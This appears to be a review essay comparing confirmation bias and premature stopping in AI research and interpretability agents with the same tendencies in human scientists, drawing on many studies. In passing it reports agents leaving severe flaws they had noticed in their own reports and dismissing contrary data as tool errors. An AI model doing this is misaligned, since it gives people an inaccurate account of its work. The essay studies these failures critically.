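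A case from Zhang and Li is harder to judge. The researchers moved the values of RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein, from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found values of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, decided that the gene's column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" based on known biology. It was right that something was wrong with the column. Also, someone who is 99.9% sure of the biology and thinks that one column in a hundred is mislabelled should still be 91% sure of the biology after seeing these data.

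Zhang and Li acknowledge that distrusting a surprising measurement can be good practice, but object that the agent distrusted only evidence against the expected answer. Reasonable distrust does not explain most of their results well. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed changes that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only 67% of the time.

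An agent that distrusts only the results that contradict its hypothesis can become confident in a false one. Suppose "zebras" is false, the agent initially gives it a probability of 0.5, and it runs 20 tests, each with a 10% chance of error. On average, 18 results will contradict the hypothesis and 2 will support it by mistake. An agent that counts all 20 will reject "zebras" with near certainty. One that dismisses the 18 contrary results as tool errors and accepts the other 2 will raise the probability to 0.99. To avoid this, an agent should check supporting results for errors as carefully as contrary ones.

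Accepting an odd result too readily is also a mistake. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent running on MiniMax-M3 that simulated a battery and concluded that one kind of wear was almost undetectable from the battery's voltage. The agent presented this as a critical finding, but it came from a tenfold error in units. The result contradicted a published paper that had detected this wear, which was a good reason to check the calculation first.

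An interpretability agent rarely has such strong grounds for its first guess about a neuron. If it guesses "zebras" from 15 photographs of zebras, the photographs fit "stripes" equally well, so they give it no reason to assign "zebras" a probability above 0.9. If the neuron also responds to a picture of a striped shirt, and the agent has checked that the picture really shows one, that result should normally be enough to make it give up "zebras".

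## Why do agents settle on one idea and stop early?

Suppose an agent answers "zebras" after two pictures of zebras, with most of its budget unused. Its instructions may have encouraged it to stop, or its training may have rewarded finishing quickly. It may explore poorly regardless of what it believes, or it may cling to a belief it held before the first test. It may also never have thought of an alternative, such as stripes. These explanations make different predictions, so experiments can distinguish some of them. However, most of the relevant experiments used agents that were doing tasks other than interpretability.

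### The agent decides when it is done

Many interpretability agents decide for themselves when to stop and how much evidence is enough. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) used a version of MAIA running on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to name features of an image network. Their prompt includes the instruction "When confident, stop writing code" and lets the agent answer at once "if the exemplar evidence is already decisive". That evidence is a written summary of the four pictures that most activate the feature. The software asks for a conclusion after 25 rounds, but an agent that is confident after one round can stop then.

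Other parts of the prompt encourage more testing. They instruct the agent to treat a label such as "dog" as a starting hypothesis and check whether colour, texture, shape, a single part or the background causes the activation. The prompt also asks for a "specific visual concept", which may lead the agent to choose narrow labels. The agent named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the pictures that activate it more plausibly show a chainsaw handle. The label is too narrow, but the cause could be the request for a specific concept rather than early stopping.

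Khan and colleagues gave their agent a stricter procedure. Before each validation, the agent writes down which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. However, it stops work on a component after one verdict of "supported", and after a refutation it tests another hypothesis, up to a limit of three. If all three hypotheses are wrong and each has a 10% chance of passing its test by mistake, the agent will accept a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Requiring each hypothesis to pass a second independent test would reduce this to about 3%. Even an unbiased agent could therefore often stop at a wrong answer under the one-test rule.

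*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) suggests that poor instructions are not the main reason agents stop at the wrong time. It tested agents that answer questions by querying a source that sometimes fails. With permission to answer without evidence, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but at the wrong moments. On 55% of the questions whose source recovered after three failures, it answered before it had received any real result. In another condition, the researchers added the agent's own judgment of each result to its context, along with a running count of the useless ones. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still did not base their stopping on the count.

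Whether agents stop early when they are free to choose depends heavily on the model. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested eight models on coding tasks with obstacles that never cleared. Some models usually ended their runs themselves, while others often ran to the 80-step limit.

### Weak exploration

An agent can also settle too early when it has no belief to defend. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), Choi, Li and colleagues had an agent pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners. Partner A answered correctly 60% of the time and partner B 50%. The agent did not know these rates, but it saw each partner's record before every choice. The researchers ran the task 30 times, for 50 rounds each, with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three models tended to commit to one partner within a few rounds and choose it almost every time afterwards. In many runs they chose the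 worse partner and never reconsidered.

A few rounds are weak evidence about partners this similar. If the agent tries each partner three times, B will have the better record 25% of the time and the two will tie 31% of the time.

An agent that always picks the partner with the best record can get stuck after two rounds. Suppose A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right, which happens 20% of the time. A's success rate is then 0%, and B's can fall but never reach 0%, so the agent will never return to A. A standard algorithm that Choi and colleagues ran for comparison avoids this by adding a bonus to the score of a partner it has rarely tried. It explored both partners and then mostly chose A.

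The models barely tried the other partner, which is better evidence of poor exploration than ending up with B. Even an agent that split the 50 rounds equally would find A ahead only about three times in four, and choosing B throughout loses just five correct answers on average. Attachment to knowledge from training can't easily explain why the models explored so little, because they knew nothing about either partner beforehand. A lack of instructions probably doesn't explain it either, because in a more complex version of the task, agents told to balance exploring with using what they knew often did worse than random choice.

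*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models use their results to choose better experiments. They tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 96 hidden systems such as circuits, ciphers and puzzles. A model could query a system for a fixed number of turns and then had to predict the system's output on new inputs.

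Doubling the turns from 10 to 20 raised average accuracy by more than 10% in three of the six kinds of task and had little effect in the other three. The gains were larger on easy systems than on hard ones, especially for weaker models. On hard systems, DeepSeek-V3 gained almost nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning still improved considerably. Extra experiments may not account for all of these gains, because the longer version also allowed two attempts at each test question instead of one.

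In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues withheld all results until the last turn, so the models had to plan their queries without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini scored about the same with and without feedback on circuits and ciphers, so they apparently made little use of each result when choosing the next query.

For one circuit with eight input wires, o4-mini received feedback after each query but still followed a fixed routine. It tried all wires off, each wire on by itself, and one of the 28 possible pairs on together, and then got every test question wrong. Switching on one wire at a time cannot reveal how two wires combine. For example, "either wire is on" and "exactly one wire is on" give different outputs only when both are on.

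The number of turns was fixed, so this is not evidence of premature stopping. But it suggests that stopping early may sometimes make little difference to what an agent learns, if it would have spent the remaining turns on more of the same queries.

### Attachment to prior beliefs

One explanation, the closest to the usual meaning of confirmation bias, is that agents hold on to their initial beliefs. If so, their beliefs should change too little when new results arrive. Akke, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) reported the opposite in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven search problems in chemistry, biology and materials science. In one, the model had to find the conditions that gave a chemical reaction its highest yield, choosing among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand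 (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst), solvent, temperature and concentration. In each of ten rounds, it picked five combinations and saw their results.

GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning in each round and estimated, for every option (such as a particular ligand), how likely the model thought that option was to be in the best combination. Akke and colleagues also calculated these beliefs directly from how often the model picked each option. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

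The researchers then used a property of rational belief. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. One of their two measures compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls:

Uncertainty = 1 − Σ (belief)²

Excess movement = Σ (change in belief)² − fall in uncertainty

Suppose an agent gives each of two ligands a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty is 0.5. If one belief rises to 0.8 and then returns to 0.5, the total movement is 0.36. Uncertainty has not fallen, so the excess is +0.36. If the belief instead rises to 0.8 and then to 1, the movement is 0.26 and uncertainty falls by 0.5, so the excess is −0.24. Either result can happen by chance in a single run, but a rational agent's excess averages zero over many runs. A positive average means the agent overreacts to new results,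 and a negative average means it underreacts.

All the models overreacted on every problem where the researchers could estimate their beliefs. The first results moved the models' beliefs about three times as far as later ones. Errors in estimating beliefs can make even a rational agent seem to overreact, so the researchers corrected for them and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent. The belief estimates were also overconfident, which could come from the models or from GPT-5-mini, and they covered only single options, not combinations.

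Overreaction can itself make an agent settle too early, because an agent that drops its original guess after one striking result may then accept whatever that result suggests. MAIA fits this description because it let one new underwater picture outweigh 15 photographs.

The models' reasoning traces also expressed an intent to explore. A language model that read the traces found exploratory hypotheses in 92% of them, and 94% of those hypotheses mentioned at least one option that the model being studied then picked. Akke and colleagues also had each trace scored from 0 to 1 for intent to explore, and compared this score with how new the chosen experiments actually were. One measure of newness was the share of components that differed from the most similar past experiment, so changing only the solvent in a five-component reaction would count as 1/5.

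For models with reasoning but no tools, this measure did not correlate with stated intent. These models chose experiments closer to past ones than almost any statistical method in the comparison did. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness, and conclude that the models do try to explore but are poor at recognising where they would learn most. A one-sentence instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty did not significantly change how new the experiments were.

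To test whether the history was responsible, the researchers removed past results from the prompt of an agent that could still learn from the data through a statistical tool. The agent's choices became more varied and better matched its stated intent to explore. Part of this change may reflect the tool's suggestions, since the agent had less information of its own to rely on. Staying close to good results can be sensible when the goal is a high yield, but it is riskier when the goal is an explanation. For example, an agent that tries a zebra, a horse and a tiger stays close to its history and never tries the striped shirt.

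Akke and colleagues found one clear case of a model relying on prior knowledge. The best ligand for the reaction was the little-known CgMe-PPh. When the researchers replaced all chemical names with unrelated words, GPT-5.4 chose this ligand in 48.5% of its selections. With the real names, it chose CgMe-PPh in only 5.6%, less than the 8.3% expected from random choice among 12 ligands, and chose the widely cited X-Phos in 63.3%. It sometimes described CgMe-PPh as potentially valuable to explore but then did not try it. Qwen3.5 showed a similar but weaker pattern, and the other three models did not show it clearly.

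The overall result may also depend on how much the models already knew. Akke and colleagues dropped one dataset because every model named one of the three best candidates in its first round. On the remaining problems, the models did not seem to know the best answer. Zhang and Li's models, by contrast, knew most answers in advance and often kept them when the data supported a different answer. An agent studying an unfamiliar neuron is probably more like Akke and colleagues' models.

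Prior knowledge may still encourage early answers in some perception tasks. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) describes agents that inspect a handwritten digit piece by piece. Several agents named the digit after seeing little of it, with much of their viewing budget left. The researchers suggest that recognizing part of a familiar stroke made the agents too confident. Comparing these results with results on unfamiliar symbols would test this explanation.

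### Training that rewards finishing tasks

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. If the only reward is for completing the task, training reinforces gathering information only when it leads to success. A model should therefore explore less after such training than before it.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, made this comparison in May 2026. They placed agents in three text-based worlds, with up to 100 steps and no task except to explore. They then counted the share of important places, objects and possible actions that each agent discovered, which they call coverage:

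| Model and world | Steps before training | Steps after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, household | 36.8 | 11.8 | 19.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 63.4 | 7.4 | 32.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, crafting | 50.8 | 8.7 | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, household | 19.2 | 35.5 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 87.8 | 43.4 | 29.3% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, crafting | 21.9 | 14.5 | 20.6% | 10.8% |

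Coverage fell in all six cases, and the agents stopped sooner in five of them. Only the training changed, so these results are better evidence of a cause than a comparison between different models would be. When Ye and colleagues also rewarded exploration, coverage was higher.

The training did improve task performance, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average success from 24.9% to 68.4%. Exploring less may simply be efficient on familiar kinds of tasks, but it becomes a problem when the agent faces something new and still explores too little.

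It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5% coverage in the same worlds, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4.1. Training a capable model to complete tasks may not have the same effect, or other parts of its training may offset it. Finding objects in a simulated house is also more obviously exploration than thinking of an input that could refute a hypothesis.

*DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from the benchmark SeekBench that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Without the rate for the same models before training, this high rate does not show that training caused them to stop early.

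### Failure to think of the right hypothesis

If the main problem is that agents never think of the right hypothesis, hints about the answer should help more than extra tests. Consistent with this prediction, GPT-4 improved when given a few example words, and Qwen3 models improved when given a list of candidate rules.

In June 2026, Khan and colleagues found instead that the stronger models' first hypotheses usually fit their observations. More failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code errors or hypotheses the agent never resolved. The best model on each measure named the right general role for 79% of components and the right overall task for 83% of circuits.

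Fitting the observations is a low standard, because "zebras" also fits them. The circuits were also simple, with fewer than two components on average, and the agent received five examples of correct inputs and outputs. A component that helps to count letters has far fewer plausible roles than a neuron in an image network has plausible concepts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Khan and colleagues' agent also correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. But components that do arithmetic also have few possible roles.

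An agent can overlook the right option even when its prompt lists it. GPT-5.4's prompt listed only 12 ligands, including CgMe-PPh, but the model did not mention CgMe-PPh at all in 20% of its runs with real chemical names.

### Which of these is confirmation bias?

Only some of the proposed causes count as confirmation bias, which requires the agent to favour a hypothesis it already holds:

| Proposed cause | Is it confirmation bias? | More precise description |
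|---|---|---|
| The agent decides when to stop | Only if it accepts its hypothesis on weaker evidence than it would need to reject it | Premature stopping |
| Weak exploration | Not necessarily, since it can occur without any prior belief | Early fixation, or context-stickiness |
| Attachment to prior beliefs | Yes, if it affects how the agent chooses or weighs evidence | Confirmation bias |
| Training that rewards finishing | No, but it could produce biased testing or early stopping | A cause in training |
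| No right hypothesis | No | Narrow search |

There is fairly good evidence that weak exploration can occur without attachment to prior beliefs. The models in Choi and colleagues' study had no prior knowledge of their partners, and those in Akke and colleagues' study stayed close to their past choices even when unrelated words replaced the chemical names. Models also often failed to explore even when they had planned to.

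Weak exploration is hard to separate from a failure to think of the right hypothesis, because each can cause the other. An agent that tests only animals never sees a striped awning produce a high activation, so nothing prompts it to think of stripes. Without that idea, it has no reason to test an awning.

Premature stopping is the hardest behavior to attribute to a cause. Choi et al., Yin et al. and Akke et al. all fixed the number of rounds, so their agents never had to decide when they had enough evidence. Ye et al. let agents decide when to stop, but those agents were exploring a world rather than defending a hypothesis.

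A model can settle on an interpretation before its output shows this, so the final answer or a single trace may not be enough to tell when it settled. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) tries to detect this by running the same input several times and comparing the model's internal activity at a given step. Similar activity across runs suggests that the model has already settled, but not necessarily too early, because the activity would also be similar if the evidence so far clearly supported one answer.

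## How does this compare with human scientists?

Human scientists also favour tests that fit their ideas, distrust unwelcome results and sometimes stop too early. But nobody has given people and interpretability agents the same target and counted how often each group does these things. Most comparisons have to set people doing one task beside agents doing another:

| Point of comparison | Evidence on people | Evidence on agents or language models | Same task? |
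|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Scientists and ministers playing Wason's number game | Models playing a longer version of the game | No |
| Response to unexpected results | Biologists in laboratory meetings | Agents identifying chemicals and analysing gene data | No |
| When they stop | Physicians who made diagnostic errors | Individual runs of interpretability agents | No |
| Personal stake | Moon scientists, and volunteers testing someone else's idea | Agents that received a false claim in their instructions | No |
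| Criticism by colleagues | Journal referees | Agents reviewing their own reports | No |
| Shared errors | Referees from one school of thought | Models that remember the same published result | No |
| Quality of explanations | Published accounts of circuits, and experts using MAIA's tools | Agents studying the same circuits and neurons | Yes |
| Efficiency of experiments | 24 machine-learning experts | 20 language models working on the same problems | Yes |

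The studies that used the same task measured how good the results were, so they provide little direct evidence on bias.

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for behaviour ranging from deliberately building a one-sided case, as a lawyer does, to favouring one side without noticing. It is hard to tell which of these an agent is doing, so the only fair way to compare agents with human scientists is by their behaviour.

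### Choosing tests

Scientific training does not seem to protect people from one-sided testing. Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, compared 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 conservative Protestant ministers on Wason's number game. The two groups did not differ significantly in reasoning skills, but the ministers waited longer before proposing a hypothesis and ran more experiments for each one.

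Mahoney (1977) reports in *Publication Prejudices* that scientists and ministers both mostly sought confirmation, and that the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often. With only 45 people, even a difference that large could be due to chance, so the study does not show that scientists reason worse than ministers. The game also had nothing to do with the scientists' own fields, where they might know which rival explanations to test.

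Mahoney also cites a survey of scientists from across the United States. More than half did not recognise as valid the basic argument that a hypothesis is false if a result it predicts does not occur. Someone can reason this way in practice without recognising the rule on a questionnaire, so the survey is weaker evidence than watching scientists at work.

We can't tell from I:C ratios whether language models test more one-sidedly than scientists do, because Wason's players followed different rules and he counted negative tests differently. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* gave people and models the same puzzle about a machine, but it measured how quickly they eliminated explanations rather than how one-sidedly they tested.

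In two studies, from 1977 and 1978, the psychologists Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney gave students a task closer to real research. The students fired particles at shapes on a computer screen and tried to discover the laws governing what happened. In the first study, they could choose between scenes that would probably confirm their hypothesis and scenes that would let them test alternatives. They tended to choose the confirming scenes, but they usually rejected a wrong hypothesis when a result clearly contradicted it. In the second study, the simulated world was more complex, and students often kept a hypothesis after a contrary result or returned to it later.

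In the simple world, these students chose one-sided tests but responded well to contrary results, so they had only one of the two failings described earlier. An agent could do the same, and its I:C ratio would make it look more biased than it was.

Seeking confirmation can also be a good way to begin. A new hypothesis is usually rough, and early experiments often go wrong. If one test in ten gives a false result, a correct hypothesis has a 65% chance of at least one contradiction in ten tests. A researcher who gave up at the first contradiction would therefore discard most correct ideas within ten tests. Some psychologists recommend looking for support until the hypothesis is well developed, and then trying hard to refute it.

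This defence works only if the researcher eventually tries to refute the hypothesis. A scientist can spend years on a question, but an agent that spends most of a short run collecting supporting evidence may never get to the tests that could prove its hypothesis wrong.

### When results contradict the theory

The best record of how working scientists treat unexpected results comes from three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended their weekly meetings, interviewed the scientists and read their draft papers. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed recordings of 12 of these meetings. The scientists discussed 165 experiments on subjects such as how HIV inserts itself into a host cell:

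| What happened | Number of results |
|---|---|
| All results discussed | 417 |
| Contradicted the scientists' predictions | 223 |
| – first explained by a fault in the method | 196 |
| – first explained by existing or revised theory | 27 |
| Contradictory results that the scientists followed up | 154 |
| Contradictory results that then appeared again | 84 |
| – now explained by a fault in the method | 33 |
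| – now explained by theory | 51 |

The scientists offered a theoretical explanation 12% of the time when a result first contradicted a prediction, and 61% of the time when the result appeared again.

This increase alone does not show that the scientists became more open-minded. Repeating an experiment helps rule out one-off mistakes, so surprising results that recur are more likely to be real, and even unbiased scientists would explain more of them by theory.

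The figures allow a rough check on whether the scientists blamed their methods too readily. Of the 154 surprises they followed up, 70 did not recur, and 33 recurred but still seemed to come from a fault in the method, for a total of 67%. The scientists had initially blamed the method for 88% of all surprises. If the surprises they followed up were typical, they were too quick to blame the method, but they were right more than half the time. This check relies partly on the scientists' own later explanations, which could also be biased.

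In interviews, the scientists said they were cautious because they knew how often experiments go wrong. They also ran control experiments with known outcomes, which can reveal a faulty method. But when a result agreed with their prediction, they typically moved straight on to the next experiment, even though some of those 194 results probably came from faulty methods too. As the earlier zebra calculation showed, researchers who check only the results that contradict their predictions can become confident in a false hypothesis.

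Fugelsang and colleagues then studied the same behaviour in a controlled experiment. They showed 32 people a series of patients who had taken either a red or a blue pill and were either happy or neutral afterwards. In some versions, the researchers gave a believable explanation of how the red pill could improve mood. In others, they said the pill acted on bacteria with no direct link to happiness. After every 10 patients, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness.

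Participants responded to the data in every version, but more strongly when the pill had a believable mechanism. Strong data raised their ratings by 2.03 points over weak data for pills with a believable mechanism and by 1.27 points for pills without one. After 40 patients, the difference between these two effects was no longer statistically significant. However, participants still rated pills with believable mechanisms higher, so more data had reduced the influence of the theory without removing it.

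They quickly accepted that a pill with a believable mechanism did little, but they needed data from more patients to accept that a pill without one worked. General caution about surprising effects explains this better than loyalty to the theory they had received.

Agents also blame their tools, as the one that submitted the isopropyl ester did. A biologist might well have done the same at first, but the laboratories followed up 69% of their unexpected results, while the agent left the contradiction unresolved.

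The biologists did not follow up 31% of surprises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a contradiction unresolved in 23% of traces. These figures should not be compared, because the first is a share of contrary results and the second is a share of whole runs. The biologists could also return to a surprise at a later meeting. A fair comparison would count how often an agent repeats or modifies an experiment after a contrary result, and no published study of agents does this.

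### First ideas and early stopping

Experts can stay attached to a first idea even while they try to find a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) tracked the eye movements of expert chess players trying to solve a chess problem. The players' first idea drew their attention towards information that fit it and away from information that did not, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

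The models that Akke and colleagues studied showed a similar gap between their stated intention to explore and the experiments they chose. The causes may be quite different in people and models, but in both cases a sincere-sounding statement such as "I am now considering alternatives" is poor evidence of a real search.

Bilalić and colleagues point out that the same mechanism helps chess players respond quickly in familiar positions but leads to errors when their first idea does not suit the position. An agent's first guess about a neuron could likewise save time when the neuron responds to a simple concept such as "pizza", but mislead the agent when the neuron responds to two unrelated things.

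The closest human parallel to premature stopping is premature closure in medicine, which means accepting a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. In 2005, Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine and found that premature closure was the most common cause.

This finding concerns physicians treating patients, and it is not a measure of how often they stop too early. Graber and colleagues started from cases in which the diagnosis was wrong, so they did not count physicians who stopped too early but happened to be right. Anyone who studies only an agent's wrong answers will miss the same kind of case.

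Physicians also have reasons to stop testing that an interpretability agent lacks. Another test can delay treatment or injure the patient, whereas drawing one more picture takes an agent only a little computing time. A physician could therefore be justified in stopping when an agent with the same remaining doubt would not be.

The best evidence on how humans do interpretability is that experts using MAIA's tools made far more interactions on some difficult neurons than on a typical one. Without counts for MAIA on the same neurons, this does not show whether the agent stopped sooner than the experts did.

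### Personal stake

Scientists' careers and reputations are tied to their theories. In the early 1970s, Ian Mitroff interviewed about 40 scientists who worked on the Apollo moon missions. He found that they were deeply committed to their own theories and considered this a good trait. Mitroff concluded that scientists should admit their biases openly and argue for the hypothesis they favour. His interviews are good evidence of what the scientists valued, but they do not show how commitment affected their handling of particular measurements.

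People seem to test an idea more critically when it belongs to someone else. In *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, participants readily looked for evidence against a hypothesis that Cowley and Byrne attributed to an imaginary participant.

An agent has no career to protect, but it could still be biased toward its earlier guesses, because they and the arguments for them remain in the text it reads before each decision. In Eulig's particle experiment, one agent rejected someone else's false claim but missed its own error. This fits the human pattern, but it is a single case, and the two errors were of different kinds. To test whether ownership matters, researchers would have to present the same hypothesis to one agent as its own and to another as a colleague's.

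### Criticism by colleagues

A group can reach the right answer even if each of its members is biased. Suppose one researcher is convinced that the imagined neuron responds to zebras, and a colleague is equally convinced that it responds to stripes. The colleague tests a striped awning to support "stripes". This is a negative test of the zebra hypothesis, and the high activation refutes it, even though neither researcher was trying to refute their own idea.

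This works only if the members of the group disagree. If both researchers accept the wrong zebra hypothesis, neither will challenge it.

Mahoney tested how impartially scientists judge each other's work. He sent a short paper to 75 referees of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned a review. The paper described an invented experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity when they are rewarded for it. Behaviourists generally denied that they do. Some referees received results that supported the behaviourist view. Others received the same introduction, method and graph, but with two of the graph's labels swapped so that the results contradicted that view.

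| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results supported the referees' presumed view | Results contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation on publishing | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The referees rated the same method much lower when they disliked the results. Those who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, close to the average from referees who liked the results.

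A typing mistake in the paper provided an unplanned test. The method section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the table showed twelve children. Only 25% of the referees who saw supportive results noticed the problem, compared with 71% of those who saw contrary results. Each of these groups had about a dozen people. But in two other groups, which saw ambiguous results, more referees noticed the mistake when the paper interpreted the results favourably (54%) than when it did not (29%). The ratings are therefore better evidence of bias than who noticed the mistake.

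Still, the mistake illustrates why a critic's starting point matters. Suppose a sympathetic referee has a 25% chance of noticing an error and an unsympathetic one has a 71% chance. Three sympathetic referees working independently would have a 58% chance of catching it between them, which is worse than a single unsympathetic referee. Three unsympathetic referees working independently would catch it 98% of the time.

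*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports that agents often identified a severe flaw in their own report and then left it in place. If a human author ignored such a flaw, a referee might still refuse to recommend publication. No study has compared agents with human referees by giving both a paper with a known error and results that they either expect or do not expect.

### Shared errors

Copies of one model could be much less useful to each other than human colleagues are. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of overlooking a particular flaw. Five such reviewers would all miss it about 8% of the time if they made their mistakes independently, but 60% of the time if they were copies that always overlooked the same things, as often as a single copy would.

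Real copies probably fall in between, because the same model can produce different answers to the same question. Anthropic's auditing agent succeeded more often when the researchers pooled its parallel runs, so the runs cannot all have found the same evidence. However, copies that find different evidence can still misinterpret it in the same way.

A copy that reads an earlier run's reasoning may adopt its mistakes. Ríos-García and colleagues started agents near the end of failed chemistry runs, and those agents seldom recovered. A human scientist who joins a failing project may also be influenced by the team's beliefs, but no one has tested people on the same chemistry tasks.

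Using models from different companies does not remove all shared errors. Haklay and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge their agent's answers, and found that both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of remembering the published account of the Mary and John circuit. If that account contained a mistake, the agent could repeat it from memory and the judge could mark the answer correct. Human researchers can also share errors because they read the same papers. The scale differs, however, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, all of which have learned the same account.

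### How human researchers explain networks

Human interpretability researchers have also settled on attractive explanations without testing them properly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relied too much on intuition and striking pictures, and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

One of their examples is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. If the map highlights a cat's ears, people can easily conclude that the network relies on ears to recognise the cat. In 2018, other researchers tested several of these methods by replacing a network's learned values with random ones. This erased what the network had learned, yet many of the methods produced almost the same maps as before. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of a simple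 program that traces edges.

The original maps had looked convincing because people also notice edges. A map would have looked sensible whether or not the method worked, so a sensible-looking map was almost no evidence that it did. Testing the hypothesis "trains" on another picture of a train has the same fault. Randomising the network was a better test because a working method and an edge detector should then give different results.

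Leavitt and Morcos also discuss a common way to explain a single neuron, which is to generate the picture that activates it most strongly. They describe an imagined neuron that responds to random static. The method could produce a plain grey square for this neuron, which would mislead a researcher who trusted the picture. MAIA made a related mistake when it treated one highly activating underwater scene as typical.

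Researchers found a neuron in a language network that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Others later disabled the neuron, and the network could still identify sentiment almost as well. This result counts against the claim that the network depends on that neuron, but it does not prove that the neuron had nothing to do with sentiment, because other neurons may carry the same information.

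Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a vague claim testable, starting with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function". (A DNN is a deep neural network, and a feature-selective neuron responds mainly to one kind of thing.) No experiment could refute the claim, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. Their improved version predicts that disabling neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and more so for neurons that respond more strongly. They add a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves through patterns across many neurons. If so, removing such a pattern should do more damage than disabling single neurons. Both predictions could fail, and the same experiments can favour one hypothesis over the other.

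*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* supports its argument with chosen examples, so it does not show how common these mistakes were. Its authors also had their own position to defend, having published experiments suggesting that networks do not need highly selective neurons. Their examples also support the view that groups correct individuals, because other researchers exposed the faults. But by then people had applied saliency maps to medical images.

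Human descriptions of single components can also be incomplete. In 2024, researchers studying how the small language model Pythia-160M completes the Mary and John sentences labeled one of its attention heads a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues checked the label because their agent's experiments did not consistently show the head attending to the previous token. They found that it attended most to that token in only 42% of texts.

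The original description could still be right for the Mary and John sentences, where the component supposedly passes information about a name to the next position. But it would be a mistake to assume that the component does the same everywhere. An agent makes the same mistake if it tests "previous token" only on sentences from the original task. A single component is weak evidence of how often published descriptions are wrong.

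Haklay and colleagues also applied their weight-swapping test to the groups of components that human researchers had published. Scores range from −1 to 1 and are higher when components resemble others in their own group more than those outside it.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published human groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
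| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The component groups published by human researchers scored higher than the agent's average on all five circuits, though only slightly on two of them. The agent's best run beat the published groups on three circuits, but this comparison favours the agent because its best run was picked from many using the same score. The published groups were also the final results of long projects, while the agent sorted components into groups from its written descriptions without running any further experiments. The table suggests that people did somewhat better overall, but it does not show whether they did so by testing more rival hypotheses.

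### Experts and models on the same research problems

The most direct comparison of human researchers with recent models comes from outside interpretability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave both groups eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each person or model described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carried them out. Differences in the participants' programming skill therefore could not explain why some did better than others.

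Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end AI chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem without AI help in designing experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match the expert's 40-hour score is twice as efficient.

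Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems. The model's final scores were only slightly better than the experts', at about 1.14 times as far above the score of a simple starting solution.

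These results, published in October 2026, are good evidence that a current model can choose productive experiments. But the aim was to raise a score, and a participant can do that without understanding why a change worked. Suppose a model changes both the training data and the learning rate, and the score improves. It can keep both changes, whereas an interpretability agent would still have to find out which one caused the effect.

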